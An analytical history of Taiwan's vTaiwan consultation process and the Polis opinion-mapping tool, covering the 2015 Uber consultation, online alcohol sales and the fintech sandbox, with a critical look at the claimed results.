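# vTaiwan and Polis: Audrey Tang and Taiwan's online consultations on Uber, alcohol sales and fintech

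## How vTaiwan began and how Polis maps opinion, 2014–2015

vTaiwan is a public consultation process in which Taiwanese citizens, officials, companies and experts discuss a proposed rule, online and then face to face, so that the government can base a regulation or a bill on whatever they agree about. Volunteers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of civic technologists, built it with Taiwan's cabinet in 2014–2015. The v stands for "virtual". From mid-2015 some of its consultations used Polis, a tool that asks people to vote on one another's short statements, sorts the voters into groups that voted alike, and picks out statements that different groups both support. The best-known advocate of the process is Audrey Tang (唐鳳), a programmer who worked on it as a volunteer and later became Taiwan's digital minister.

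### The occupation of parliament and a minister's request

On 18 March 2014 hundreds of young activists, most of them students, occupied Taiwan's legislature to stop a trade pact with China that the ruling party, the Kuomintang, was pushing through. They objected to both the pact and the secrecy around it. The protest, which became known as the Sunflower Movement, ended after 22 days, when the government promised closer parliamentary oversight of the agreement. *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, an essay by Tang on the website of PDIS, a government digital office, cites a later poll in which 76 per cent of the public remained dissatisfied with the government.

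g0v had existed since late 2012. Its name comes from a trick with web addresses. Government sites in Taiwan end in gov.tw, and anyone who typed a zero for the letter o could reach a volunteer-made version of the same service. The history that g0v has published records that its first hackathon, a meeting at which programmers and others build prototypes together, filled an 80-person auditorium. During the occupation g0v volunteers ran live video and typed transcripts, and Tang supplied 300 metres of network cable to link the occupied chamber with the crowds outside. Liz Barry (2016), in *vTaiwan*, recalls walking among strangers who were debating policy points with sticky notes. Barry, an open admirer of the movement, argues that the occupiers had outdone the government at demonstrating democracy and that legislators afterwards wanted to show goodwill.

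Jaclyn Tsai, a former IBM lawyer, was then the minister without portfolio who coordinated technology policy across ministries. One of her difficulties was that the labour ministry wanted to consult people who worked from home but could find nobody to represent them, because the programmers, designers and musicians among them shared no union. At a g0v hackathon in December 2014 she asked the volunteers for a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy rationally. Tang's slides from the following year, 唐鳳 (2015), *g0v*, date the request to 20 December and record that she asked, more specifically, how Taiwanese start-ups could avoid having to register in the Cayman Islands.

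Tang was not yet a minister when vTaiwan began, becoming digital minister in October 2016 and head of the new Ministry of Digital Affairs in 2022. In a transcript on that ministry's website, Tang recalls starting at the end of 2014 as a "reverse mentor", a younger person who advises the cabinet. PDIS's *Interview with Congressional Quarterly* (2021) identifies Tsai as the minister whom Tang advised. *Civic Hacking and our Political Future* (Frenkiel, 2016) still introduced Tang in February 2016 as a civic hacker working in the voluntary sector. Tang was therefore both a volunteer on the early process and an adviser to the minister who had asked for it, and is the source of much of what outsiders know about how it worked.

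### Four stages and a promise to answer

vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) names four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation.

Anyone may propose a topic at an open weekly meeting. According to Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021), a wiki account of the method, the topic goes forward only if vTaiwan's facilitators adopt it and the relevant government body agrees to take part. Tang's slides list four conditions the volunteers set: the people mainly affected had to be internet users, the topic had to bear directly on a law or regulation, the ministry had to arrive without a preset solution, and the first discussion had to last at least 30 days. Tang has described refusing a ministry's repeated requests to take on same-sex marriage, on the ground that internet users had no special standing in the matter.

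The opinion stage takes about a month. Organisers publish background papers and a glossary, then collect views through questionnaires, a forum or Polis. In the reflection stage, the main stakeholders, experts and officials meet in person. The meeting is streamed live, with a chat room for everyone else. Facilitators start with the facts, then move to people's feelings about them, then ideas, and finally decisions. They follow this order because, according to Tang, people who have already settled on an idea find it hard to relate to an alternative.

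In the last stage, organisers turn the "rough consensus" into a guideline, a policy or a bill. The term comes from the engineers who set internet standards and means agreement good enough to proceed on without a formal vote. *vTaiwan* (Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, 2018), a paper Tang co-wrote, presents an evolving rough consensus as the way the community speaks to those in power. The sequence is loose in practice. *CrowdLaw for Congress* (Noveck, Dinesh and colleagues, 2020), which calls the last stage "ratification", reports that some issues took three months and others more than a year.

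The government appears to have promised to answer each point of consensus, but not necessarily to act on it. Barry writes that Tsai offered "binding consultation", in which the government either commits itself to the points of consensus or explains one by one why it cannot yet carry them out. Noveck and colleagues describe the same point-by-point reply. Tang's essay for PDIS states outright that the government has no obligation to follow vTaiwan's recommendations. This reading fits all three accounts. Such a promise is more than most consultations offer, but it left the decision with the ministries and depended on ministers who wanted to keep it.

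### The forum, and why it did not suit Uber

The first version of vTaiwan ran on Discourse, a standard discussion forum. Each ministry had an account and promised to reply within seven days when a moderator called on it. Ministries could also call on each other publicly. Tang gives the example of a question about whether customs data could identify regular importers who were evading tax. After seven days, the finance ministry replied that another agency was responsible. The volunteers tagged that agency, which admitted within another week that Japan and Singapore had such a system and Taiwan did not. Tang believes a private letter would not have produced that answer, because no other ministry would have been watching.

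The first topic, a new legal form for closely held companies, went well. Discussion opened on 1 February 2015. By Barry's count, it drew about 200 suggestions online, 2,000 viewers of the live video and 20 people who contributed face to face. A working group recruited from the online commenters listed what the law must, should and may contain. The economics ministry then put the list into legal language, with each provision linked to the recommendation behind it. Barry writes that parliament enacted the result on 1 May. Tang's slides give a more precise sequence, in which the draft went to the legislature on 1 May and a committee of both parties approved it on 1 June.

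But participation stayed low. Barry puts the average at tens of people per topic, even with three volunteers moderating full time. Tang's slides list 1,000 commenters by December 2015, which also works out to tens of people per topic across roughly a dozen topics. Forum participants had to read a thread before writing a reply, and each reply gave the next person more to read and the moderators more to check. vTaiwan's unusually conscientious moderators cut the abuse out of posts, kept any useful sentences, and wrote privately to the authors to explain, which they could not have done for thousands of angry drivers.

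In early 2016, Tang described further problems that Uber raised. The process drew its legitimacy from including all the domestic stakeholders, who would then find it hard to disown the outcome. Uber was a foreign company and could ignore whatever they agreed, and even seizing a local office would have done it little harm. No ministry would sponsor the topic either. The transport ministry had been fining Uber and saw no sense in deliberating with lawbreakers. Uber's lawyers said it was an e-commerce company and so a matter for the economics ministry, which did not want to take on the dispute. Tsai thought that tax and insurance made it a matter for the finance ministry, which had never dealt with a business of this kind. The people most affected drove for a living, and Tang thought they would give a consultation only a few seconds, about as long as a red light, and had no time to study slides.

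Chia-Liang Kao, a co-founder of g0v, had already tried Polis on a dispute among organisers of open-source conferences, where it showed them what they agreed on. Polis was then a proprietary product of a small Seattle company. The volunteers accepted the risk of relying on it partly because they hoped government use would push the company to publish the code, which it did by 2016. Barry writes that participation rose a hundredfold once vTaiwan adopted Polis, but Barry's figures, from tens of people to an average of about 1,000 per issue, imply an increase of at most a hundredfold. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that now maintains Polis, calls the Uber consultation the first test of vTaiwan in its summary *vTaiwan*. The consultation was the first to use Polis, but Barry lists it as vTaiwan's twelfth topic.

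### From votes to a map

A Polis participant sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Anyone can add a statement for others to vote on, but nobody can reply to one. Tang gives this design choice much of the credit for the tool's civility. Organisers enter a few seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on, and moderators can reject submissions that are off topic or repeat an earlier point. vTaiwan's page for the Uber conversation, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers in private cars"), asked people to begin with "I feel", to put separate feelings in separate statements, and to avoid questions. A note added that the system was meant to find the range of groups and the opinions they shared, not to count heads.

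*Polis*, a paper by the tool's developers (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), describes how the map is calculated. The software starts with a table that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records an agree as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. The calculation doesn't use the wording of the statements, so the software handled Chinese without any adaptation.

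Most participants vote on only some of the statements, but the next step needs a full table, so Polis fills each gap with the mean of the votes that the statement did receive. Suppose ten people voted on a statement, with six agreeing, two disagreeing and two passing. The mean is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4, and everyone who never saw the statement gets 0.4 in that column. This amounts to assuming that a missing voter resembles the average voter. Nearly the whole row would be guesswork for someone with very few votes, so Polis drops participants who voted on fewer than seven statements, a threshold that Small and colleagues concede is somewhat arbitrary. After this cut and the moderation of statements, 1,238 of the nearly 2,000 people in the Uber conversation remained in the analysis.

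With 100 statements, each row now describes a point in a space of 100 dimensions, which nobody can look at. Principal components analysis reduces it to a flat map. The method finds the single direction along which participants differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining difference. Each direction amounts to a set of weights, one per statement, and a participant's position along it is

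position = sum over all statements of (vote − mean vote on that statement) × weight

If people who agree that Uber is safe also tend to disagree that the state should ban it, those two statements get large weights of opposite sign on the same axis. A statement that everybody supports hardly affects anyone's position on the map, because the votes barely differ from the mean. The map therefore shows disagreement, and points of consensus are almost invisible on it until Polis identifies them separately.

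In this formula, a filled-in vote equals the mean and adds zero, so people who voted on few statements cluster near the centre whatever they think. To correct this, Polis multiplies each participant's distance from the centre by √(C / Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number on which that participant voted. Someone who voted on 25 statements out of 100 ends up twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues call the correction "somewhat ad hoc" and report a bug that weakened it in heavily moderated conversations. Two axes also leave out much of the variation in the votes. In the Uber conversation, they captured about 28 per cent of it.

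Polis then draws the opinion groups on the flat map with k-means clustering, where k is the number of groups. The algorithm starts with k centre points, assigns every participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle. (To save computing time Polis first bundles participants into up to 100 small clusters and groups those.) It tries k = 2, 3, 4 and 5 and compares the results by their silhouette score. For one participant the score is

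silhouette = (b − a) / (larger of a and b)

where a is the average distance to members of the participant's own group and b the average distance to members of the nearest other group. A value near 1 means a snug fit, and a value below 0 suggests that the participant belongs next door. Polis keeps the k with the best score, and changes the number of groups on screen only after a new k has come out best four times in a row. Since k starts at 2, the procedure always reports at least two groups, even for a crowd whose opinions shade evenly into each other. The existence of groups on a Polis map is no evidence by itself that the public is divided into camps.

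### Scoring the statements

Once the groups exist, Polis asks how each one voted on each statement. Its estimate of agreement in group g is

P = (1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

Passes count as votes, so a statement scores lower when many people pass on it. The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing an extreme score. With no votes, P is ½, and with a single agree vote it is ⅔, whereas a plain percentage would be 100%.

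To describe what sets a group apart, Polis computes representativeness:

R = P inside the group / P outside the group

An R of 3 means that a group's members are three times as likely as everyone else to agree with a statement. Polis calculates the same ratio for disagreement, and weights R by a test of statistical significance so that a statement with a high ratio from only a few votes does not rank at the top.

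Group-aware consensus serves the opposite purpose, which is to find bridging statements. It is the product of P over all the groups:

group-aware consensus = P(group 1) × P(group 2) × …

Take a conversation with two groups, of 60 and 40 people, in which everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agrees in group of 60 | Agrees in group of 40 | Overall agreement | P in each group | Group-aware consensus |
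|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 54 | 6 | 60% | 0.887 and 0.167 | 0.148 |
| Statement Y | 33 | 22 | 55% | 0.548 and 0.548 | 0.300 |

X would win a simple vote because more people support it. Y scores twice as high on group-aware consensus because the smaller group's rejection of X lowers X's product. X describes the larger group well, with an R of 0.887 / 0.167, or about 5.3. Y has an R of almost exactly 1, so it doesn't distinguish one group from the other.

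The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the measure as protection against a tyranny of the majority, and explains that one small, united group can keep a statement from scoring high even when every other group supports it unanimously. The formula ignores group size, so 20 people can outweigh 500. This can protect a minority or give it a veto, depending on who the 20 are. The page also warns that the score can change considerably with how the algorithm draws the groups. The number of groups matters too. A statement with 80 per cent support in every group scores 0.64 across two groups and 0.33 across five, so scores from different conversations are not comparable. A high rank also does not imply enthusiasm, since Y ranks first in this table with the support of barely more than half of each group.

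### What Polis lacked in 2015

The software that Small and colleagues describe in 2021 is not quite the software that Taiwanese drivers used in 2015. Polis now chooses which statement to show next by a weighted lottery. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* lists what raises a statement's chances: it helps to place people on the map, it seems likely to win broad agreement, it is new, or few people pass on it. Small and colleagues give the weight as

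priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

where N is the number of votes so far and E measures how far from the centre a person would land who had agreed with that statement and voted on nothing else. The last factor is 9 for a brand-new statement, 2 after 15 votes, and close to 1 after 50. None of this existed at the time of the Uber conversation. Tang described the earlier system as one that tried to give every statement about the same number of views, and because attention spread so thinly, the developers advised moderators to admit fewer statements than they would now.

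The date of the group-aware score is less certain. vTaiwan's page for the Uber conversation pointed to a tab of opinions shared by people with different positions, so Polis displayed common ground in some form in 2015. But the facilitators drew up their agenda by hand. They exported the votes, sorted the statements by percentage of agreement, and took those above 80 per cent. Polis produced no automatic report until about 2017. A formula that Tang quoted around that time counted any group with less than half in favour as zero, which is stricter than the product formula that Small and colleagues later published. The published formula probably had no part in selecting the Uber statements.

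How much this matters depends on the sizes of the groups. With groups of 60 and 40, a statement cannot reach 80 per cent overall without at least half of the smaller group, so a plain cut-off favours agreement across groups, much as a bridging score does. With groups of 90 and 10, a statement can reach 80 per cent without any votes from the smaller group.

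## The Uber consultation of 2015 and the rules that followed

Uber began operating in Taipei in July 2013, registered as a data-processing and electronic-information business rather than a transport company. The Control Yuan's *調查報告* ("investigation report"), a 2018 inquiry by Taiwan's government watchdog, describes how the company first worked with drivers from rental firms and then recruited people without professional licences to carry passengers in their own cars. According to Tang, passengers on this second service, UberX, had no insurance protection and Uber paid no tax, so it could undercut the taxis. Uber said it insured its passengers and obeyed the tax law.

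Taxi drivers had little income to lose. The transport ministry put their average earnings at a little over NT$20,000 a month, though it acknowledged that they might underreport. More than half of Taiwan's roughly 87,000 taxis operated in and around the capital. According to a 2015 city survey cited by the Control Yuan, drivers there spent over ten hours a day on the road, two-thirds of that time without a passenger.

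The ministry started fining Uber in September 2014. In January 2015 it told the company's representatives that the government would not exempt Uber from the rules on private and commercial vehicles, that the ministry had authority over its transport business, and that Uber had to pay tax on its Taiwanese income. Officials had therefore settled on these demands six months before the public voted in the consultation.

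Tang says the organisers limited the discussion to drivers without professional licences who carry passengers for money, and left out Uber as a company and the sharing economy in general. The question on the consultation page was less specific. It was whether UberX, which offered "different choices and experiences", had to obey the same laws as taxis and rental firms.

### A month of voting

On 30 June 2015 the organisers entered the first ten seed statements. Three were for voters to identify themselves as taxi drivers, Uber drivers or users of the app. The other seven were opinions on topics such as peak-time prices, insurance, tax and a crackdown on unlicensed taxis.

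Moats and Tseng's *Sorting a Public?* dates the public voting from 15 July to 14 August, while Uber's own analysis of *UberX 自用車載客* gives 17 July to 15 August. Time zones probably explain part of the difference, because Moats and Tseng's data use Pacific time, 15 hours behind Taipei. The first burst of statements from the public is stamped 18:44 on 16 July, which was the morning of 17 July in Taiwan. Anyone who voted on 15 July may have had the link early.

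The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertisements to reach men and women from a wider range of regions. Participants still decided whether to take part, so the percentages below describe them and not the Taiwanese public.

Accounts of how many people took part vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Moats and Tseng give 1,737 participants, who cast 47,539 votes, or about 27 each. Small and colleagues analysed the 1,238 people who voted on at least seven statements. A 2016 Shareable article, *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, reports 3,000 participants. That figure may include visitors who never voted. Moats and Tseng number participants in order of arrival, and someone who wrote a statement on 6 August was number 2,582. Other popular accounts give 4,000, which matches nothing in either dataset.

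| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,737 | Participants in Moats and Tseng's data |
| 1,238 | Participants with at least seven votes, whom Polis placed on the map |
| 3,000 | Probably everyone who opened the conversation |
| 196 | Statements submitted, including those that moderators removed |
| 98 | Statements left after moderation |

### What divided people and what they shared

Polis sorted the participants into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. The first axis of the map separated these groups and captured 22 per cent of the variation in votes. The second captured only 6.2 per cent and seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation. Small and colleagues think it was so weak because most people wanted some regulation, whatever they thought of Uber. The pro-Uber group grew from 54 to 56 per cent of participants, according to figures that Tang published in 2016 and Nishio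 translates in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*

In the statements most typical of the anti-Uber group, participants called for shutting UberX down at once, without consulting the public, and described riding in it as risky. Members of the pro-Uber group preferred Uber even when there were plenty of taxis on the street, and thought its drivers drove more safely. In Uber's analysis, 81 per cent of those who had used Uber thought UberX already protected passengers well enough, compared with 34 per cent of those who had not.

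Uber's analysis also gives the number of voters on some of the statements that did well overall. The lowest support that each of these statements could have had in the smaller group (44 per cent) can be calculated by assuming that everyone in the larger group (56 per cent) agreed and that both groups voted in proportion to their size.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Voters | Agreed | Minimum in the anti-Uber group |
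|---|---|---|---|
| Use Uber's challenge to improve taxi supervision, so that taxis match Uber's quality | 233 | 95% | 89% |
| Vet drivers and protect passengers; safety comes first | 471 | 94% | 86% |
| UberX should carry passenger liability insurance | 555 | 92% | 82% |
| Set fair rules for transport and do not protect vested interests | 429 | 86% | 68% |
| A form of carpooling in which the driver charges passengers is workable | 487 | 82% | 59% |

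So people on both sides of the divide did agree. But the famous statement about taxi quality, which had 95 per cent agreement, drew the fewest voters of the five, a number equal to less than a fifth of the people on the map.

Wording made a large difference to how people voted. Small and colleagues found that the anti-Uber group rejected a claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi service could improve. The groups disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer and whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated, but they agreed that safety was the top priority and that regulation should be fair. Small and colleagues take this as evidence that an open-ended survey finds subtleties a fixed poll would miss. The results also suggest that some statements won agreement across the groups by leaving out the part in dispute. For example, someone who wants UberX banned and someone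 who wants a new law to permit it can both vote for fair rules.

### The conversation day by day

To see how the two groups had formed, Moats and Tseng had a data scientist at Polis recalculate the groups for each of 30 days, and drew the results as a series of networks. Each network has one kind of dot for participants and another for statements, with a line wherever a participant agreed with a statement. A layout program pulls connected dots together. Moats and Tseng coloured the participants by Polis group to compare the groups with the pattern of agreement, and read the statements in the order people wrote them.

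Polis found four groups on 15 July, three on 16 July, and two from 17 July until the end. The networks show many agree votes linking the two groups. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked Uber's prices and flexible work, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted compulsory insurance and compliance with local rules. Moats and Tseng conclude that the "anti-Uber" group opposed legalising Uber in its existing form, and that the name is too crude.

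Moats and Tseng also suspect that sorting participants into groups encouraged the quarrel. Statements praising Uber as better than taxis appeared on 17 July, and over the following days supporters and critics seemed to answer each other in waves, although Polis allows no replies. Participants had been split into two groups slightly before this change in tone. Moats and Tseng say it is impossible to know whether the groups caused the polarisation or reflected it.

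The evidence for a causal effect is weak. The network for 15 July contains only about 30 participants and the one for 17 July just over 100, so a few newcomers could easily have changed the number of groups. Many demands to suspend Uber had also arrived on 16 July, while Polis still showed three groups, and only the pro-Uber side of the quarrel came after the split.

Moats and Tseng also acknowledge that their networks may make participants look less polarised than they were, because they leave out disagree votes, which Polis uses. Such a network places two people who both want insurance closer together, even if one votes against everything else the other supports. But the map that Small and colleagues published does include disagreement, and it also shows one continuous spread of people with two poles rather than two separate clusters.

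Their findings on moderation are stronger. Moderators deleted statements that were long, unclear or contained several opinions, and often replaced them with shorter versions. Several participants wrote angry paragraphs asking why the government let an illegal business carry on. The moderator removed these and apparently condensed them into one statement, which said that the government should suspend Uber and that citizens need not give their opinions. That statement received more disagree votes than any other.

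The appendix to the study lists 145 statements, the last from 9 August, and marks 65 as removed. The moderator's account had entered 44 of the 80 that remained. These include the statement on fair rules and, it seems, the one on passenger insurance, which was entered before public voting opened. Small and colleagues present the insurance result as an example of consensus that emerged from the participants, but the participants were voting on a proposal that the organisers had supplied. Tang says that the anti-Uber group moderated its position after about a week and fell back on the ministry's duty to act against all unlicensed drivers, but the statement about that duty was already among the seed statements from 30 June.

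Small and colleagues, writing before this criticism, defend moderation as a way to make good use of people's time. They say the moderators removed only statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The developers concede that moderation can introduce bias and that Polis relies on benevolent moderators. They also advise against yes-or-no questions, a point similar to Moats and Tseng's complaint that the Uber question encouraged people to split into two camps.

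The two papers still differ on the display of groups. Small and colleagues hoped that showing people their groups together with their common ground would help break deadlocks, but knew of no study that had measured the display's effect. Moats and Tseng propose that Polis look for at least three groups and take account of the wording of statements. A minimum of three would be as arbitrary as a minimum of two, but considering the wording might help more, since many participants were arguing about whether Uber was a taxi firm or a technology company, which votes for or against statements capture poorly.

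### The meeting of 27 August

The stakeholders met on the evening of 27 August, and nearly 200 people watched online. (Shareable reports 1,875 attending, possibly a count of later views.) The transcript on archive.tw (2015) shows officials from the transport, finance and economics ministries meeting with Uber, the Taiwan Taxi fleet, the chairman of a Taipei taxi association and several academics. The facilitator called the evening "stage zero", a continuation of the opinion gathering.

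The participants in the meeting drew different conclusions from the same votes. The facilitator, who admitted that some of the joint recommendations contradicted each other, presented a legal institute's summary, which reduced American practice to oversight, tax and registration (including insurance). Tang later described the consensus as tax, registration and insurance. The transport ministry's representative, who spoke before Uber, argued that other countries were introducing rules for the company that resembled Taiwan's existing taxi rules. In its presentation, Uber chose the statements that favoured the sharing economy, flexible work and new regulation. Both sides could support fair regulation because each understood it differently.

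The sharpest exchange was about insurance. Uber advertised NT$20 million of cover for passengers and third parties, and a critic asked which company provided it. Uber's representatives said an international policy would pay if the driver's own insurance was insufficient, but they did not name the insurer or produce the policy. Uber's lawyer eventually said the company would show it to Jaclyn Tsai's office. The lawyer also indicated that professional licences and police checks were lesser obstacles than the vehicle rules. Uber said starting a rental firm took NT$5 million in capital and ten new cars.

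The taxi industry was more open to a deal than its protests suggested. Taiwan Taxi said it could match Uber's service if the government let it charge more than the metered fare for better cars. The association's chairman offered to supply Uber with taxis but objected to its 20 per cent commission. Tsai closed by asking Uber to disclose its Taiwanese income and to say clearly who would be responsible after an accident.

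According to Shareable's article, which draws on a talk by Tang, Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators. The transcript is less clear. Uber's lawyer said the company had proposed ways to help drivers get licences, then asked whether Taiwan needed another taxi company. On 24 November, Uber's regional manager made a firmer promise, telling the cabinet that the company would arrange local insurance, pay tax, and either apply to run a taxi service or work with legal transport firms. The Control Yuan found that Uber took no concrete steps to carry this out.

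### A new kind of taxi, and a billion dollars in fines

Shareable reports that the government agreed on 23 May 2016 to ratify the points of consensus. The ministry completed the resulting rules on 25 October. They created the multi-purpose taxi, which takes bookings through an app and must not be yellow or carry a roof light. It may not cruise for passengers or wait at ordinary ranks. The app must identify the driver, track the journey, estimate the fare, accept electronic payment and let passengers leave a rating. Operators set their own fares within a range that the local government approves.

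This is the change that the consultation most plausibly influenced. Statements in favour of passenger ratings and trip records had won broad support, and Taiwan Taxi had asked for flexible fares. Yet the ministry's representative had mentioned at the August meeting that officials were already discussing high-grade taxis, and the Control Yuan describes the scheme as a copy of Uber's model, meant to help taxis compete. The consultation may therefore have shaped the scheme or sped it up without being its origin. Taipei Times (2016) quoted a driver in August that year who complained that officials had paid little attention to taxi drivers when discussing the plans. By April 2018 only 1,112 of Taiwan's taxis, about 1.3 per cent, had joined.

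UberX, meanwhile, kept operating. In November 2015 a Taipei court ruled for Uber in a case over the ministry's attempt to suspend its operations, as Taipei Times (2015) reported. In July 2016 taxi drivers surrounded the legislature with about 2,000 cabs to demand enforcement. Legislators then raised the maximum fine for an unlicensed transport business to NT$25 million, about US$790,000, from 6 January 2017. Officials had fined Uber 513 times in the 28 months before the increase took effect, for a total of NT$73 million, and they imposed 43 fines worth NT$1.03 billion in the five weeks after it.

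In January 2017 Uber sought a compromise by launching a service with licensed taxis, but it had no intention of dropping UberX, its private-car service, according to the Taipei Times' *Uber Taiwan to launch service using taxis*. In talks that month, the government held to its demands for tax, insurance and regulation. Uber suspended UberX on 10 February. It had run the service for more than 17 months after the stakeholder meeting but stopped within five weeks of the higher fines, so enforcement explains the end of UberX far better than the consultation does.

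Uber returned on 13 April 2017 in partnership with rental firms, whose drivers needed professional licences. By mid-2018 it had not paid the new fines. The Control Yuan reported concerns that drivers were attaching themselves to rental firms only on paper and working as taxis, and it doubted that repeated heavy fines would help the taxi trade. In its 2019 statement *Service Continues*, Uber described the arrangement as fully legal and said it involved 10,000 drivers and more than 200 rental businesses.

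In February 2019 the ministry proposed to close this route. Its amendment, Article 103-1 of the transport regulations, required rental cars with drivers to charge by the hour or day and return to the garage after each trip. About 5,000 Uber drivers protested in Taipei on 21 April, according to a commentary in Taipei Times (2019), which described the measure as a way to protect the taxi fleets. Uber complained that the ministry had excluded drivers, rental firms, consumers and platforms from its consultation on the change.

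Tang, by then a minister, was urging Uber to move into the multi-purpose category. In a conversation on 10 April, transcribed in archive.tw's *Meeting with Amit Jain* (2019), Jain objected on Uber's behalf that the category capped the number of licences and ruled out dynamic pricing. Tang replied that it did allow surge pricing, and that this came out of the 2015 consultation.

Uber did eventually make the move, and Tang describes it as a legal taxi company, Q Taxi, under the multi-purpose rules. Tang says it never charges less than the metered fare. Passengers can also use its app to call cars from established fleets. Tang attributes the change to social norms, not force, which is hard to reconcile with the fines of 2017 and the rule change of 2019. The consultation gave public backing to demands the government had largely made already, and perhaps helped design the category Uber finally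 joined. The arrangement does not include the legal route for unlicensed drivers in private cars that Uber had sought in 2015.

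## Alcohol sales, the fintech sandbox and the loss of government backing, 2016–2026

By late 2015 Taiwan's finance ministry had been trying for about four years to legalise online alcohol sales. It had consulted alcohol merchants, e-commerce platforms and groups worried that children would find it easier to buy alcohol, but had made no progress. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), officials and activists then took the question to vTaiwan, where about 450 people proposed solutions and voted on them from early March 2016. Within weeks they recommended limiting online sales to a handful of platforms and distributors, requiring payment by credit card, and having buyers collect their orders from convenience stores. The government wrote these safeguards into a draft bill and sent it to parliament in late April.

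The participants very probably used Polis, because the tool works by having people make proposals and vote on them, and the magazine's source for the result is Colin Megill, one of Polis's founders. Megill said the deadlock "resolved itself almost immediately" once the opposing sides saw each other's ideas, because each was willing to give the other what it wanted.

At least one child-protection group, the Child Welfare League Foundation (2016), still objected. On 30 April, in *反對政府開放網路販酒* ("Against the government opening up online alcohol sales"), it criticised both of the main safeguards. It said that teenagers could hold a supplementary credit card from the age of 15, and that the payment system could not tell a supplementary card from a main one or check the holder's age. On convenience stores, it cited a consumer group's 2013 check in 14 cities and counties, in which 79 per cent of the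 stores illegally sold alcohol to minors. The foundation may not have taken part in the consultation, so its protest doesn't disprove Megill's account of those who did, but it does show that the dispute continued outside the consultation.

Parliament never passed the bill. Tsai Ing-wen's government took office in May 2016 and withdrew all pending bills, which observers attributed to a wish to set its own agenda. Some years later, legislators considered another amendment to allow online sales. Shan reports in *Groups oppose bill to allow sale of alcohol online* that three groups concerned with addiction and drunk driving opposed it, again because card payments could not establish a buyer's age and convenience stores sold to minors.

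The consultation turned a four-year stalemate into a bill in under two months, but a decade later the law it set out to change is still in force, and selling alcohol online is still illegal. In August 2026 Kaohsiung's city finance bureau reminded residents that each offence carries a fine of NT$10,000 to NT$50,000 (王, 2026, *網路販售、免稅菸酒轉售恐觸法 高市財政局提醒3大常見違規*). Offering a bottle on Facebook or in a messaging app is an offence even if nobody buys it.

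### The fintech sandbox

MIT Technology Review also credits vTaiwan with an act that created a regulatory sandbox for financial technology. A sandbox lets a firm test a service on real customers for a limited time without obeying all the usual rules. In the 2021 interview published by PDIS, Tang gives the example of a bank with no branches that lends to 18-year-olds without a credit history, judging them by how regularly they pay their phone bills. If the trial fails, the investor bears the cost and everyone learns from it. If it succeeds but parliament needs years to change the law, the firm may keep operating without competitors until then. Tang counts this temporary monopoly as part of the incentive to apply.

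Parliament passed the act on 29 December 2017. According to the Taipei Times, the financial regulator can exempt an approved firm from many rules, but not from the laws on money laundering and terrorist financing. A review committee, with outside experts in a third to half of its seats, must decide on an application within 60 days. Trials last 18 months, and the regulator may extend them to 36. Within 90 days after a trial ends, the committee reports to parliament on the results and on which rules should change.

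There is little evidence for vTaiwan's part in this. Tang claimed it in January 2020 in a conversation with Beth Noveck, who directs the Governance Lab at New York University, and Noveck's colleague Dane Gambrell. In the transcript on archive.tw (2020), Tang says that a vTaiwan process generated the fintech sandbox and later ones for self-driving vehicles, 5G and the platform economy. Tang gives no participant numbers, statements or votes, and neither Tang nor MIT Technology Review connects Polis with the case.

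Other accounts trace the act to different origins. According to the Taipei Times, Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, initiated the bill, and a British scheme inspired it. *Regulatory Policy from Passive Defense to Active Assistance*, Ja-Lin Wu's 2025 doctoral dissertation on the act, also points to the many countries that copied Britain's sandbox after 2016 and to pressure from Taiwanese legislators. Jason Hsu may have been a link between vTaiwan and the legislators, because he had helped set up vTaiwan and, as an opposition legislator, welcomed the act when it passed. So a consultation may well have helped put the idea on the agenda, but there is no sign that a public vote shaped the provisions.

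Few firms have used the sandbox. Wu counts ten approvals in the seven years to 2025, only four of which led to services in operation.

| Sandbox | Approvals by 2024–2025 |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 175 |
| South Korea | 324 |
| Hong Kong | 361 |

Neither market size nor timing can explain the gap, since Hong Kong has about a third of Taiwan's population and South Korea started a year later. Wu blames expensive and complicated applications, the risk that a firm may complete a trial and still not be allowed to operate, and a regulator's order limiting entry to services that would break an existing rule. If the regulator applied that order strictly, it might have turned away Tang's imaginary bank, which no law permitted or prohibited.

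### Where the numbers come from

Noveck and Gambrell told Tang in 2020 that they regularly used Uber and online alcohol sales as examples of what vTaiwan had done. By then the alcohol bill had been dead for more than three years. The totals people quote for vTaiwan have a similar weakness.

MIT Technology Review reported in August 2018 that vTaiwan's own website listed 26 cases and claimed that 80 per cent of them, or about 21, had led to "decisive government action". This phrase could cover much less than a law. The magazine itself named the alcohol rules among vTaiwan's results, although the same article described how the bill died.

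By January 2020 the 26 cases were being described as "26 pieces of legislation", a statistic that Gambrell asked Tang to update. Tang replied that a few had moved from draft to law but that the number had not changed, which means that the 26 had included drafts. A new case, on electric scooters, had produced an agreement among stakeholders but no regulation. In a case on cyberbullying, participants had concluded that Taiwan did not need a new law, which may have been sensible but doesn't count as legislation. An academic paper, *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025), nevertheless repeats the claim, stating that vTaiwan has contributed to 26 pieces of legislation and engaged more than 200,000 participants. A figure of about 30 issues also circulates, but it is higher than the count Tang gave in 2020.

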